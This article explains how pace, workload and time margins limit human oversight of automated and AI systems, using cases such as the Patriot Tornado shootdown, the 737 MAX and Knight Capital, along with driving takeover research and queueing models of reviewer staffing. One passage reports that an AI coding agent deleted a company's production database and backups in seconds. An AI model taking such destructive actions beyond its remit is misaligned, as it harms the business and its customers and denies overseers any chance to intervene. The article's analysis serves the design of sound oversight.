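# How Workload, Pace and Spare Capacity Limit Human Oversight of Automated Systems

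## What people need in order to oversee an automated system

Human oversight means that people, called overseers, watch or review an automated system and have the power to stop it, change its decisions and repair the results. Regulators increasingly require it for AI systems that can do serious harm. Whether overseers can do the job depends on how fast the system works, how much else they must attend to, and how much time remains when something goes wrong.

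In the early hours of 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army crew in Kuwait was operating a Patriot battery, a ground-based system that tracks, classifies and shoots down aircraft and missiles. The radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The system sent the radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired and shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

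The crew were formally in charge. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, they would more likely have overridden the classification had they known that the Tornado was one of a pair and that the other aircraft was answering challenges normally. But the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and its only link to headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. With that equipment, a minute was too short to find out that firing was a mistake. The US Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US investigators found no negligence (American Forces Press Service, 2004). Lack of time was not the only cause. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including a fault in the Tornado's transponder and classification criteria that were far too broad.

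### Stopping, challenging and recovering

Oversight takes three abilities, and they make quite different demands on a person.

Stopping a system means halting it, or one of its actions, before it does further harm. This requires speed and a working control, but little diagnosis. An overseer who sees a factory robot about to strike a worker can press the stop button before finding out what went wrong. Challenging a decision means judging it on its merits and changing it if it is wrong. This usually takes longer, because the overseer has to examine the evidence independently, know the subject and have the standing to disagree. Recovering from harm the system has already done means finding everyone affected, restoring what they lost and keeping the service running in the meantime. This can take days of work from people who still have their ordinary jobs to do.

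People may be able to reverse an automated system's action even when they can't stop it. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent did this with a single call to the cloud provider. Nobody watching could realistically have stopped it. Thirty hours later the founder was still working to restore service, according to Aquino (2026) in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the data was eventually recovered, but cautions that some details of the episode come from the chatbot's own account.

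The crew that fired on the Tornado, by contrast, could have held their fire but could not undo the result afterwards. Air traffic controllers can change what the automation recommends, but they cannot halt the traffic while they think, because aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. An organisation can also divide these abilities among different people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) discusses the case of a company that uses AI to score recorded job interviews. The hiring manager may disregard the score for any one applicant, but only technicians and compliance officers have the authority to switch the scoring off.

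### Reviewers and supervisors, approval and interruption

Some overseers are reviewers, who judge decisions or actions one at a time. Their work comes in countable units that can wait in a queue, though delay has drawbacks. Others are supervisors, who watch one or more running systems and step in when needed. A supervisor may have almost nothing to do for hours and then face several urgent demands at once. Cases per hour is therefore a useful measure of workload for reviewers but of little use for supervisors.

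Oversight also depends on what happens when the overseer does nothing. A system that needs approval won't act without it, while a system that the overseer can only interrupt will go ahead. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe both arrangements in the Patriot missile system. In semi-automatic mode, the system queries the crew and waits for a response, which is slower and leaves more of the thinking to people. In automatic mode, it engages without them.

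According to a guess in the slides, the friendly-fire incidents of 2003 happened in automatic mode. In the Ministry of Defence's account, the crew launched the missile, which is hard to reconcile with that guess, at least for the Tornado. If the Ministry's account is right, approval before action offered less protection than one would expect. Requiring approval protects people only when the overseer can safely withhold it, and a crew who believed a missile was heading for them had good reason to think they could not.

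### Tempo, workload and margin

Operational tempo covers both how fast a system produces decisions or actions and how quickly they take effect. The PocketOS agent needed only one action, and its effect was immediate. In other systems, the difficulty is the rate of actions. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, reports that US forces, enabled by the AI command system Maven, struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. One person checking those targets one at a time for 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each.

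An invented example with smaller numbers and lower stakes makes the remaining terms easier to define. A public agency uses an AI system that suspends payments when they look fraudulent or mistaken. Each suspension takes effect before anyone reviews it, so a slow check leaves a wrongly suspended person without money for longer. The system sends each suspension to a team of three reviewers, who uphold it or lift it. A case sent to a person for a decision is called a referral. The team receives 24 referrals an hour, and each reviewer can check ten an hour, or one every six minutes.

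The team's capacity, the amount of oversight work it can do in a given time at the required quality, is 30 referrals an hour. The definition includes quality because a reviewer who clicked "uphold" after ten seconds could clear 360 cases an hour without overseeing anything. Capacity margin is the capacity left after meeting current demand, here six referrals an hour. Utilisation, the share of working time that the team spends busy, is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. If the reviewers share the work evenly, each spends 48 minutes of every hour checking and has 12 minutes left for breaks, phone calls and cases that turn out to be complicated. If demand reaches 30 referrals an hour, the team has reached saturation, and any further referrals join a backlog or get a worse check.

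Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to that person's capacity. Reviewing eight referrals an hour is therefore a heavier workload for a new reviewer than for an experienced one, and heavier at the end of a shift than at the start.

Time margin is the time available to intervene minus the time people need to do so. A team can have ample time margin but little capacity margin, or the reverse. If a claimant's payment stops on Monday and their rent is due on Friday, reviewers have four days to do a six-minute check, so any difficulty they have will come from the volume of cases. The Patriot crew had only one track to judge, so a count of cases would have shown spare capacity even though they had little time.

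### Which conditions depend on time and load

Gaube and colleagues, whose framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, treat oversight as the deliberate activity of monitoring and intervening. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To monitor, overseers need timely information, and they must notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, as well as an intervention that is available and workable at that moment. Time and workload affect four of these conditions in very different ways.

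| Condition | Effect of time pressure and load |
|---|---|
| Authority | Little on paper: a busy overseer keeps the formal right to intervene |
| Skill | Slow: it fades over months or years without practice |
| Awareness of the situation | Direct: it takes time to build and attention to keep |
| A feasible intervention | Direct: each option takes time and effort, and may lapse before anyone can use it |

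An auditor who checks only job descriptions and training records will therefore find that people have the necessary authority and skill, but will miss the two conditions that can disappear within minutes.

In an earlier and broader analysis, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have four things: causal power (they can make a real difference to the system or its effects), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation), self-control (they can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes keeping their attention on the task) and fitting intentions (they want to do the job properly). In their account, time pressure undermines causal power and epistemic access. For instance, nobody can press an override that is available for only a split second. Exhaustion undermines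 epistemic access, self-control and intentions, so together the two can affect all four conditions. However, Sterz and colleagues rely on conceptual argument and examples, and do not measure how much damage a given amount of pressure does. Gaube and colleagues also identify controllers' workload and the limited time for checking applicants as risks, but do not quantify them.

Both groups worry about overseers who are held responsible for harm but lack the means to prevent it. In Sterz and colleagues' view, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so an overseer who never had time to understand the situation is, to that extent, not to blame for the outcome. One experiment suggests that overseers feel this themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those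 who had one. These feelings may not affect how well people oversee a system, but an organisation that relies on its overseers' sense of responsibility should probably not expect it to last in a job where they cannot change anything.

### Two fields and an old warning

Much of what we know about these limits comes from human factors, the study of how people perform with equipment and procedures and how to design both to suit human abilities. The field draws on psychology and engineering, and its researchers measure things like reaction times, missed signals and mental workload. The US Army turned to human factors after the 2003 Iraq war, in which friendly-fire incidents made up 18% of the Patriot missile system's engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. The general in charge of the Army's air and missile defence centre asked for an assessment of human performance alongside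 the official inquiry.

Resilience engineering emerged in the early 2000s, with Erik Hollnagel and David Woods among its founders. It studies how organisations keep working when events go beyond what anyone planned for, so it pays close attention to spare capacity and what happens as that capacity runs out. A human factors specialist looking at the Patriot battery might ask whether a trained crew could tell a false alarm from a real one in a minute, while a resilience engineer would want to know what the battery could fall back on after deploying without its communications equipment.

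In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation tends to make an overseer's job harder. In her account, designers regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that designers could not automate, chiefly watching for faults and taking over when something unusual happens. Without routine work to keep them in practice, operators lose manual skill, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may take over as a near-novice. Their knowledge of the process fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. Yet operators have to take over when the process is already going wrong, which is when they need more skill than average and a lighter load.

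An operator also needs an up-to-date mental picture of what the process is doing and where it is heading. Bainbridge noted that manual operators built this picture by coming into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. Someone who must act suddenly has no time to do this. Checking the computer's decisions is even harder. If it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules, so the overseer can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

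Bainbridge's five-page argument about process plants and cockpits does not apply equally to every overseer. Bainbridge conceded that operators who handle frequent alarms get plenty of experience. By that reasoning, the payment reviewers, who each handle eight cases an hour, should stay in practice, at least on the kinds of case that the system refers to them. Supervisors of systems that rarely fail are most at risk of losing their skills, which is why Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, similarly argues that the design of AI agents hinders oversight and that long use of them erodes the skills that oversight requires.

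According to Bainbridge, manual shutdown is workable if the process can safely keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that unfold within seconds and without warning require a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge concluded that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

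## Comparing the time available with the time people need

A time budget works out the time margin by breaking down both of its parts. The time available runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the point where the harm cannot be undone. The time needed is the sum of five steps: noticing the sign, understanding it, deciding what to do, acting, and waiting for the action to take effect. As a formula:

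time margin = time available − (noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + taking effect)

The time available starts when a warning sign can first be seen, even if nobody sees it. An organisation that starts counting at the first phone call leaves out the time it took anyone to notice. The time available ends at the last moment when an intervention would still work, which may come well before the harm is visible. For a reviewer, the time needed also includes any wait while the case is in a queue.

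Suppose the public agency that suspends payments also uses software to send payment files to its bank. A faulty file shows up on a supervisor's screen as soon as the software sends it. The bank pays out 60 seconds later, and the agency cannot get the money back. The table gives invented times for two versions of the job, one where the screen shows what is wrong with the file and one where the supervisor has to look up the claims in a separate system.

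| Step | Fault explained on screen | Fault needs looking up |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 8 s | 8 s |
| Understanding | 10 s | 25 s |
| Deciding | 4 s | 4 s |
| Acting | 3 s | 3 s |
| Taking effect | 5 s | 5 s |
| Time needed | 30 s | 45 s |
| Time margin | 30 s | 15 s |

Both margins are positive, so on paper both versions of the job look workable.

### Why an average is not enough

What matters is the chance that the response time is shorter than the time available. That depends on how much response times vary as well as on what is typical. They tend to have a long upper tail, because a distracted or confused person can take several times as long as usual, while even the quickest person needs a few seconds. A common model for this is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. If the spread parameter σ is 0.6, about two-thirds of responses take between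 0.55 and 1.8 times the median. The chance of success is then:

chance of success = Φ( ln(time available ÷ median response time) ÷ σ )

Here ln is the natural logarithm and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

We treat the totals in the table as medians. With a median of 30 seconds, the expression in brackets is ln(2) ÷ 0.6, or about 1.16, and the supervisor stops about 88% of the faulty files in time. With a median of 45 seconds, the expression is about 0.48, and the supervisor stops about 68%. The mean response time in the slower job is 54 seconds, so a manager who knew only the mean would think the supervisor had six seconds to spare, even though nearly a third of the faulty files went through.

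Stopping 99% of the files takes a much larger margin than stopping 88%. To reach 99% within 60 seconds, the supervisor would need a median time of about 15 seconds. Alternatively, the bank could wait about two minutes for a supervisor whose median is 30 seconds. Variation in the bank's delay also reduces the share of files stopped. If the delay had a median of 60 seconds but a spread of 0.4, independent of the supervisor's speed, the share would fall from 88% to about 83%.

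These results depend on the assumed spread, which an organisation would have to measure for its own task. Driving research gives some idea of how large that spread might be.

### How long drivers take to regain control

In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself until it meets a situation it cannot handle, then asks the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, including some on simpler systems that drivers must watch throughout. Takeover time was the time from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first intervention. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, but the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

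Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, which suggests that experiments with many repeated trials underestimate how long a driver who gets a takeover request once a year would take. Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when the experimenters gave them more time. Drivers who take over slowly may therefore be choosing to look around first, rather than being unable to respond sooner. Lengthening the warning by five seconds is also likely to add less than five seconds of spare time.

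Zhang and colleagues caution against using their averages to set a safe warning time. Collisions depend on the slowest responses, and the published means left out drivers who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where the danger may not feel real. A fast takeover is also not necessarily a good one, since several studies found that hurried drivers braked or steered dangerously hard.

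*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a more recent review of 100 articles, concludes that no fixed warning time suits all drivers and situations. The studies it tabulates recommended warnings ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Individual takeover times are typically skewed towards long values, so a warning based on the mean gives slower drivers too little time. If the times were lognormal, the means and standard deviations the review lists for 28 conditions would imply spreads between about 0.26 and 0.56. The 0.6 in the bank example is slightly wider than these spreads, which come from drivers who were expecting a request and had one simple thing to do. It may be too narrow for a fault that takes real diagnosis.

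Drivers also need time to avoid the hazard after they take the wheel. Takeover time doesn't include this manoeuvre, because it is measured only up to the first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedal. Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the warning times that earlier studies had recommended and found an average of 6 seconds left over, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. If a driver takes over 2.7 seconds into a 7-second warning, the remaining 4.3 seconds are not all spare, because the driver must still complete the manoeuvre. A warning can also come too early, because drivers may mistake it for a false alarm.

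*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), by the same team, reports a simulator experiment in which 57 drivers each took over nine times at 100 km/h, with 7 seconds' warning of a crash blocking the lane. The conditions combined three traffic densities with three levels of a memory task that drivers did beforehand. Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt at greater risk. Most wanted more than 7 seconds. The fitted formula predicts that a driver who took 3 seconds to take over would have liked about 8.7 seconds' warning.

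Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers perform best with 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over. However, every driver got the same 7 seconds of warning, so those with 5 to 6 seconds left were the ones who took over within 2 seconds. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra time improved their performance or quick drivers were better anyway. Researchers would need to give drivers different amounts of warning to find out.

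### How nuclear regulators demand a margin

Nuclear safety analyses sometimes assume that operators will do something by hand, such as close a valve, before an accident gets worse. Engineers call this taking credit for the action. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), a standard also known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets time requirements that an action must meet to be credited. The intervals are minimum values for the plant's design and do not describe how long operators take, according to the summary of an earlier edition in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers validating and tracking the times.

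The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. Its guide to manual actions during fires, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007), counts an action as feasible if a crew can complete it within the time available, even if they succeed only once in three attempts. An action is reliable if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. Plants have to show that an action is both. They start with a timed demonstration and then allow for anything it left out, such as smoke, a locked door, a stiff handwheel or a faulty radio.

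In 2004 the NRC asked a panel of six experts to use worked scenarios to judge how much extra time to allow. In one scenario, a fire threatens the pumps that cool essential equipment, and two operators have to travel to different rooms, pull breakers and close a valve while keeping in touch with the control room. The scenario assumed that these actions took 24 minutes in a demonstration. The panel's estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. After considering a harder scenario and allowing some time to correct mistakes, the panel agreed that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time. The NRC later dropped the rule it had wanted this figure for, and the guide warns against treating a factor of two as a fixed requirement.

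The warning is sensible, because in the bank example twice the median response time gave only 88% success. Doubling gives 99% only if the spread is about 0.3, which is plausible for trained crews following written steps but much less so for people trying to diagnose an unfamiliar fault. The panel's figure also rests on six people's opinions about a few scenarios, so it only weakly supports a rule in any other field. The practice of running a demonstration first and then adding time for what it missed applies much better to other fields.

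Later guidance is stricter about how plants show their margins. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016) accepts a margin equal to the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible error. If a preliminary check shows a margin under 30 minutes, plants should confirm it with at least two methods, and NRC staff review it more closely. Operating crews then perform the action in real time on a simulator of the plant. If people cannot complete the action in time, the plant should consider automating it. The guidance also notes that researchers validated the older standard's intervals on analogue controls, so those intervals may not hold for digital controls.

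### Slow diagnosis in the Boeing 737 MAX

A total response time does not show which step is slow, and each step needs a different remedy. The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down to prevent a stall. Two crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down (Fortune, 2020).

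An investigation by the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to such a fault in about four seconds, but one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result "catastrophic". According to CBS News, six internal Boeing documents recorded the finding over several years, but neither the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), nor the airlines heard of it. One trial gives little information about how response times are distributed, but a test pilot should be faster than most, so a response at more than twice the assumed time was good reason to run many more trials.

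The crews had plenty of warnings but had difficulty working out which fault was causing them, and another alarm could have made that harder. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, examined the problem in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Aerospace America quotes its finding that several simultaneous alerts can add to pilots' workload, and that the alerts in these accidents did not prompt the crews to carry out the right procedure immediately.

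According to the NTSB, FAA guidance let manufacturers assume how pilots would respond, without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts. The board wanted manufacturers to test pilots with all the alerts a real failure would set off. Without those alerts, a test measures only how quickly pilots respond when they already know which problem to solve.

### Missed signs and slow stopping at Knight Capital

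Knight Capital, one of the largest share traders in the United States, was slow at every step. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician updating the software that sent Knight's orders to stock exchanges missed one of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, old code on that server began sending orders without registering that customers' orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, it made more than 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million.

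The first detectable signs of the fault were 97 emails that Knight's systems sent staff before trading began, mentioning an error in the order-routing software. Nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Once trading started, the technology team looked for the cause while the system kept running. In one attempt to fix the fault, the team removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which spread the fault to them as well. The firm had no procedures for handling an incident like this.

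Better alerts would have warned Knight earlier, possibly early enough to prevent the whole loss. But after the market opened, the costliest mistake was waiting to diagnose the problem before stopping the trading. Knight could have disconnected the servers from the exchanges without knowing about the old code. It could have removed most of the "understanding" step from the time budget by deciding in advance that unexplained trading on this scale was reason enough to disconnect.

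There may be no single point at which harm becomes irreversible. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so its deadline depended on how much it could afford to lose. A firm able to bear a $50 million loss would have had about five minutes. When harm accumulates, someone has to decide how much loss is tolerable before they can work out how much time is available.

### Two decision loops at different speeds

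So far each budget has covered a single event. When an automated system keeps making decisions, the overseer has to keep up with a changing situation. One way to analyse this is to draw the person and the machine as two linked loops, each made up of four steps: observe, orient (make sense of what was observed), decide and act. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) builds on earlier work of this kind and calls the diagrams OODA². The two loops may run at very different speeds. Wherever one passes information to the other, the analyst asks what could go wrong and traces the effects through the rest of the diagram.

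Their worked example is an imaginary AI system that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. A real incident in December 2023 inspired the example. A controller under heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. Two of the possible failures concern time: the recommendation may keep changing, or it may take too long to understand. A controller who repeatedly meets these problems may start to ignore the system, or may accept its advice without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues offer a method for finding such problems early in design, but do not test how often they occur.

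If the system revises its plan every 10 seconds and the controller needs 30 seconds to assess one, the plan has changed three times by the time the controller reaches a decision. Even if training cut this to 20 seconds, the controller would still be judging an outdated plan. Either the machine has to hold its plan until the controller decides, or the controller has to set rules for what any plan may contain instead of judging each one. The mismatch was far greater at Knight, whose system averaged nearly 1,500 trades a second.

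### When stopping is itself dangerous

Stopping first and diagnosing later works only if the stopped system is safe. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, which is why the NRC's fire guide is about reaching *and maintaining* a safe shutdown. In the pump scenario, the crew has to start the second set of cooling pumps and check that it works before switching off the first, because doing these steps in the wrong order would cause the failure they are trying to prevent.

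Stopping can also harm people who have nothing to do with the fault. If the agency's supervisor blocks a whole payment file because of a few errors, everyone else in the file goes unpaid until somebody resolves the problem. Blocking the file may still be the right choice, but the supervisor has to weigh two risks, which lengthens the "deciding" step. A control that holds only the suspect payments would shorten that step.

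Where stopping is dangerous, the time needed includes everything up to the point when the system reaches a safe condition, and pressing the button may be only a small part of that. For the car, it includes pulling over. For Knight, disconnecting the servers would have ended the faulty trades but left the firm holding billions of dollars in shares it had never meant to buy. An organisation that measures only how long its staff take to press the button will overestimate its margin.

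### When the margin is negative

People who typically need more time than they have will still sometimes succeed. If the supervisor has 60 seconds and needs a median of 75, with the same spread as before, they would stop about 35% of the faulty files. Each success can be mistaken for proof that the oversight works, and these successes also make it tempting to blame the supervisor for missing the other 65%.

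A redesign can sometimes make the margin positive. The bank could hold files for longer, or the agency could look for signs of error before sending them. Nuclear plants can also remove the diagnosis step. Crews begin what the NRC calls preventive actions as soon as they have detected and located a fire, without waiting for evidence that it has damaged anything. The drawback is that they will sometimes take equipment out of service unnecessarily.

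Where no such change is enough, people cannot control the system as it acts. They have to set limits beforehand that the system enforces automatically, or repair the damage afterward. Market circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price move, are an example of such limits. For the bank, a limit might be a cap on the total value of any file sent without approval. The cap should be no higher than the amount the agency can afford to lose or repay each time the supervisor is too late.

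Repairing the damage afterward is an acceptable substitute for timely intervention only if the loss can be reversed. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database left no useful time to intervene, but the company eventually recovered its data. The passenger deaths in the two 737 MAX crashes were irreversible, so in cases like that the protection has to be in place before the system runs.

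## Working out how many reviewers are needed

A case that takes six minutes to check may wait an hour for a decision because other cases are ahead of it. The wait depends on how many cases arrive, how long each one takes and how many reviewers share the work. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, relates these quantities and lets planners calculate how many reviewers they need.

### Why a backlog can grow without limit

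The agency's three reviewers can together check 30 referrals an hour. If 33 an hour arrive, the backlog grows by three every hour. It reaches 24 after an eight-hour day and 120 after five days, when a new referral has four hours of work ahead of it. The backlog stops growing only if arrivals fall, capacity rises or reviewers stop checking properly.

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a software team of people and AI agents, and tracks referrals with the same arithmetic. The backlog at the end of each period is the old backlog, plus new referrals, minus those people have resolved, and it cannot fall below zero. In the simulation, new referrals rise in proportion to the work the agents complete, and rise further as flaws accumulate in the code. An organisation that doubles its agents' output should therefore expect at least twice as many referrals, even if the agents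 become no less reliable.

Reviewers can't work ahead when no cases are waiting, so delays begin well before the team reaches full capacity. If no referrals arrive for ten minutes, three reviewers lose half an hour of working time between them, which they can't recover when five cases later arrive together. Even if referrals averaged exactly 30 an hour, the backlog would tend to grow because the team would need the time it had lost during lulls.

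### Average waits at three levels of demand

The usual formula for a team that shares one queue is Erlang C, named after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges. It assumes that referrals arrive at random around a steady average rate, and that each one waits until a reviewer is free. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. The version that Robbins, Medeiros and Harrison give in *Evaluating the Erlang C and Erlang A Models for Call Center Modeling* is equivalent to:

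average wait = P ÷ (cμ − λ)

Here λ is the number of referrals arriving per hour, μ is the number one reviewer can check per hour, and c is the number of reviewers. The bottom line, cμ − λ, is the capacity margin. P is the chance that a new referral finds every reviewer busy:

P = A ÷ (A + B)

A = (aᶜ ÷ c!) ÷ (1 − ρ)

B = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

Here a is λ ÷ μ, the average number of busy reviewers, and ρ is utilisation, a ÷ c. At 24 referrals an hour, a is 2.4, A is 11.52 and B is 6.28, so P is about 0.65. Dividing P by the margin of six referrals an hour gives an average wait of 0.108 hours, or about 6.5 minutes.

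| Referrals an hour | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5 | 24% | 1 min | 0.2 |
| 24 | 0.8 | 65% | 6.5 min | 2.6 |
| 28.5 | 0.95 | 91% | 36 min | 17 |

Increasing referrals by 19%, from 24 to 28.5 an hour, cuts spare capacity from six an hour to 1.5 and makes the average wait more than five times as long, at 36 minutes. A fourth reviewer would reduce that wait to about 2.3 minutes.

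These are long-run averages. A team that starts with an empty queue and runs at 0.95 would take several working days to reach them, so a one-day trial could make the staffing look adequate when it isn't.

No single level of utilisation is right for every team. Thirty reviewers sharing 285 referrals an hour would also be busy 95% of the time, but the average wait would be only about three minutes, because with 30 people somebody is usually about to finish. Small teams need proportionally more spare capacity, and dividing their work in advance makes waits much longer. If the agency gave each of its three reviewers a separate queue of eight referrals an hour, the average wait would rise from 6.5 minutes to 24, because one reviewer could be idle while cases waited for another.

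### Why variable review times lengthen waits

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula covers a single reviewer and drops the assumption that review times are exponential:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + C²)/2 × average review time

C² measures how much review times vary. It is their variance divided by the square of their mean, so it equals 0 if every review takes the same time and 1 if review times are exponentially distributed.

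For example, one reviewer with a separate queue might receive eight referrals an hour and take an average of six minutes to review each. If every review takes exactly six minutes, the average wait is 12 minutes. If review times are exponentially distributed, it is 24 minutes. If nine cases in ten take three minutes and the tenth takes 33, the average review time is still six minutes, but C² is 2.25 and the average wait is 39 minutes. Long reviews take up more of the day than their number suggests, so a new referral is quite likely to arrive during one, and others may already be waiting.

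A manager who tracks only the average review time would see no difference between these three reviewers.

### When AI saves time but lengthens the queue

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses this formula to show that an AI tool can reduce the average human time per task and still make tasks wait longer. In the paper's model, a team either does a task by hand or checks an AI tool's draft. Checking is quick, but some errors get through and come back as rework.

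In the main example, doing a task by hand takes an hour on average, with little variation (C² is 0.10). Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but in 15% of cases the reviewer misses an error, and fixing it takes about 2 hours 20 minutes on average. Using AI drafts therefore lowers the average human time per task to 0.85 hours but makes that time vary much more from task to task (C² is 1.25).

Whether manual work or AI gives the shorter wait depends on how busy the team is. When 0.5 tasks arrive an hour, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes with AI. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the wait is about 5 hours for manual work and 3.1 hours with AI. The two waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour. AI saves an average of nine minutes a task but occasionally leads to a long repair. The repairs matter more when the team has slack, and the time saved matters more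 when manual work would take up nearly all of the team's capacity.

AI can also help an overloaded team keep up, but only if enough tasks go through it. At 1.1 tasks an hour, the manual team in the example would fall further behind every day unless it sent at least 61% of tasks through the AI route. This works only because checking plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task by hand, so how fast the AI produces its draft makes no difference.

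The same accounting can change the agency's figures. Suppose that one check in 50 misses a wrongful suspension, and that each miss leads to a complaint that takes a reviewer an hour to resolve. The average human time per referral rises from 6 minutes to 7.2, and capacity falls from 30 referrals an hour to 25. At 24 referrals an hour, utilisation is 0.96 instead of 0.8, and the average wait is about 55 minutes, even before allowing for the extra variation the complaints add. If a separate department handled the complaints, the reviewers' measured utilisation would still be 0.8. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that a team pushing its rework onto customers, auditors or other departments will look more efficient than it is.

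These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not come from a real workplace. They are also calculated as if the whole team were one pool of attention, whereas in many organisations only a few senior people can judge the hard cases. The variability of human time, which drives the result, is the hardest quantity to measure because it depends on rare, expensive failures that may not surface for months. An organisation would have to follow cases long after approving them to find out which side of the crossover it is on.

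### Why busy reviewers have reason to check less

So far each review has taken as long as it takes. Bartolucci and Vivo also ask how long a reviewer *should* spend on a case when others are waiting. They have the reviewer keep the following cost as low as possible:

cost = θr + Kπe^(−κr)

Suppose a draft has a probability π of being wrong, and a missed error does harm K. Each hour of review does harm θ by delaying other cases, and κ measures how quickly checking finds errors. To minimize the total expected harm, the reviewer should skip the check unless π is greater than θ ÷ (κK). For a riskier draft, the reviewer should keep checking until the remaining chance of a missed error has fallen to that threshold.

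When the queue is congested, each hour of checking delays more people, which raises θ and therefore the threshold. In one numerical example, the number of tasks stays the same but risky drafts become more common, raising utilisation from 0.50 to 0.62 and the threshold from about 11% to 33%. A reviewer following the rule would now pass a draft unchecked even if it had a 30% chance of being wrong, although most managers would consider a utilisation of 0.62 comfortable.

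This result describes an ideal reviewer, with parameters that Bartolucci and Vivo chose, and they note that a rise in load need not raise the threshold. It is still useful because the ideal reviewer is neither tired nor complacent, so telling people to be more careful won't help much if the queue makes it reasonable to hurry. The threshold also depends on how heavily missed errors count. If the agency reports waiting times every day but discovers wrongful suspensions only months later, its reviewers will have good reason to behave as though K were small.

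### How the referral rule sets the staffing requirement

Cases reach a human reviewer because someone wrote a rule that sends them there. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes an architecture for controlling AI agents while they run, and makes such rules part of the system's specification. One example sends any purchase order of €50,000 or more to a manager. Lowering that threshold would increase referrals and lengthen the wait, steeply if the team is already busy. In Besanson's view, an organisation therefore can't write the rule separately from its staffing plan.

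Besanson uses the Erlang C formula to calculate the average wait for a reviewer, then compares it with the action's reversibility window, the time during which people can still undo the action without the cost growing. If the wait is longer than the window, human oversight of that action is only nominal, and the organisation has to add reviewers, change the rule or block the action. When nobody decides in time, SARC refuses the action by default. In the purchasing example, the manager has ten minutes to decide.

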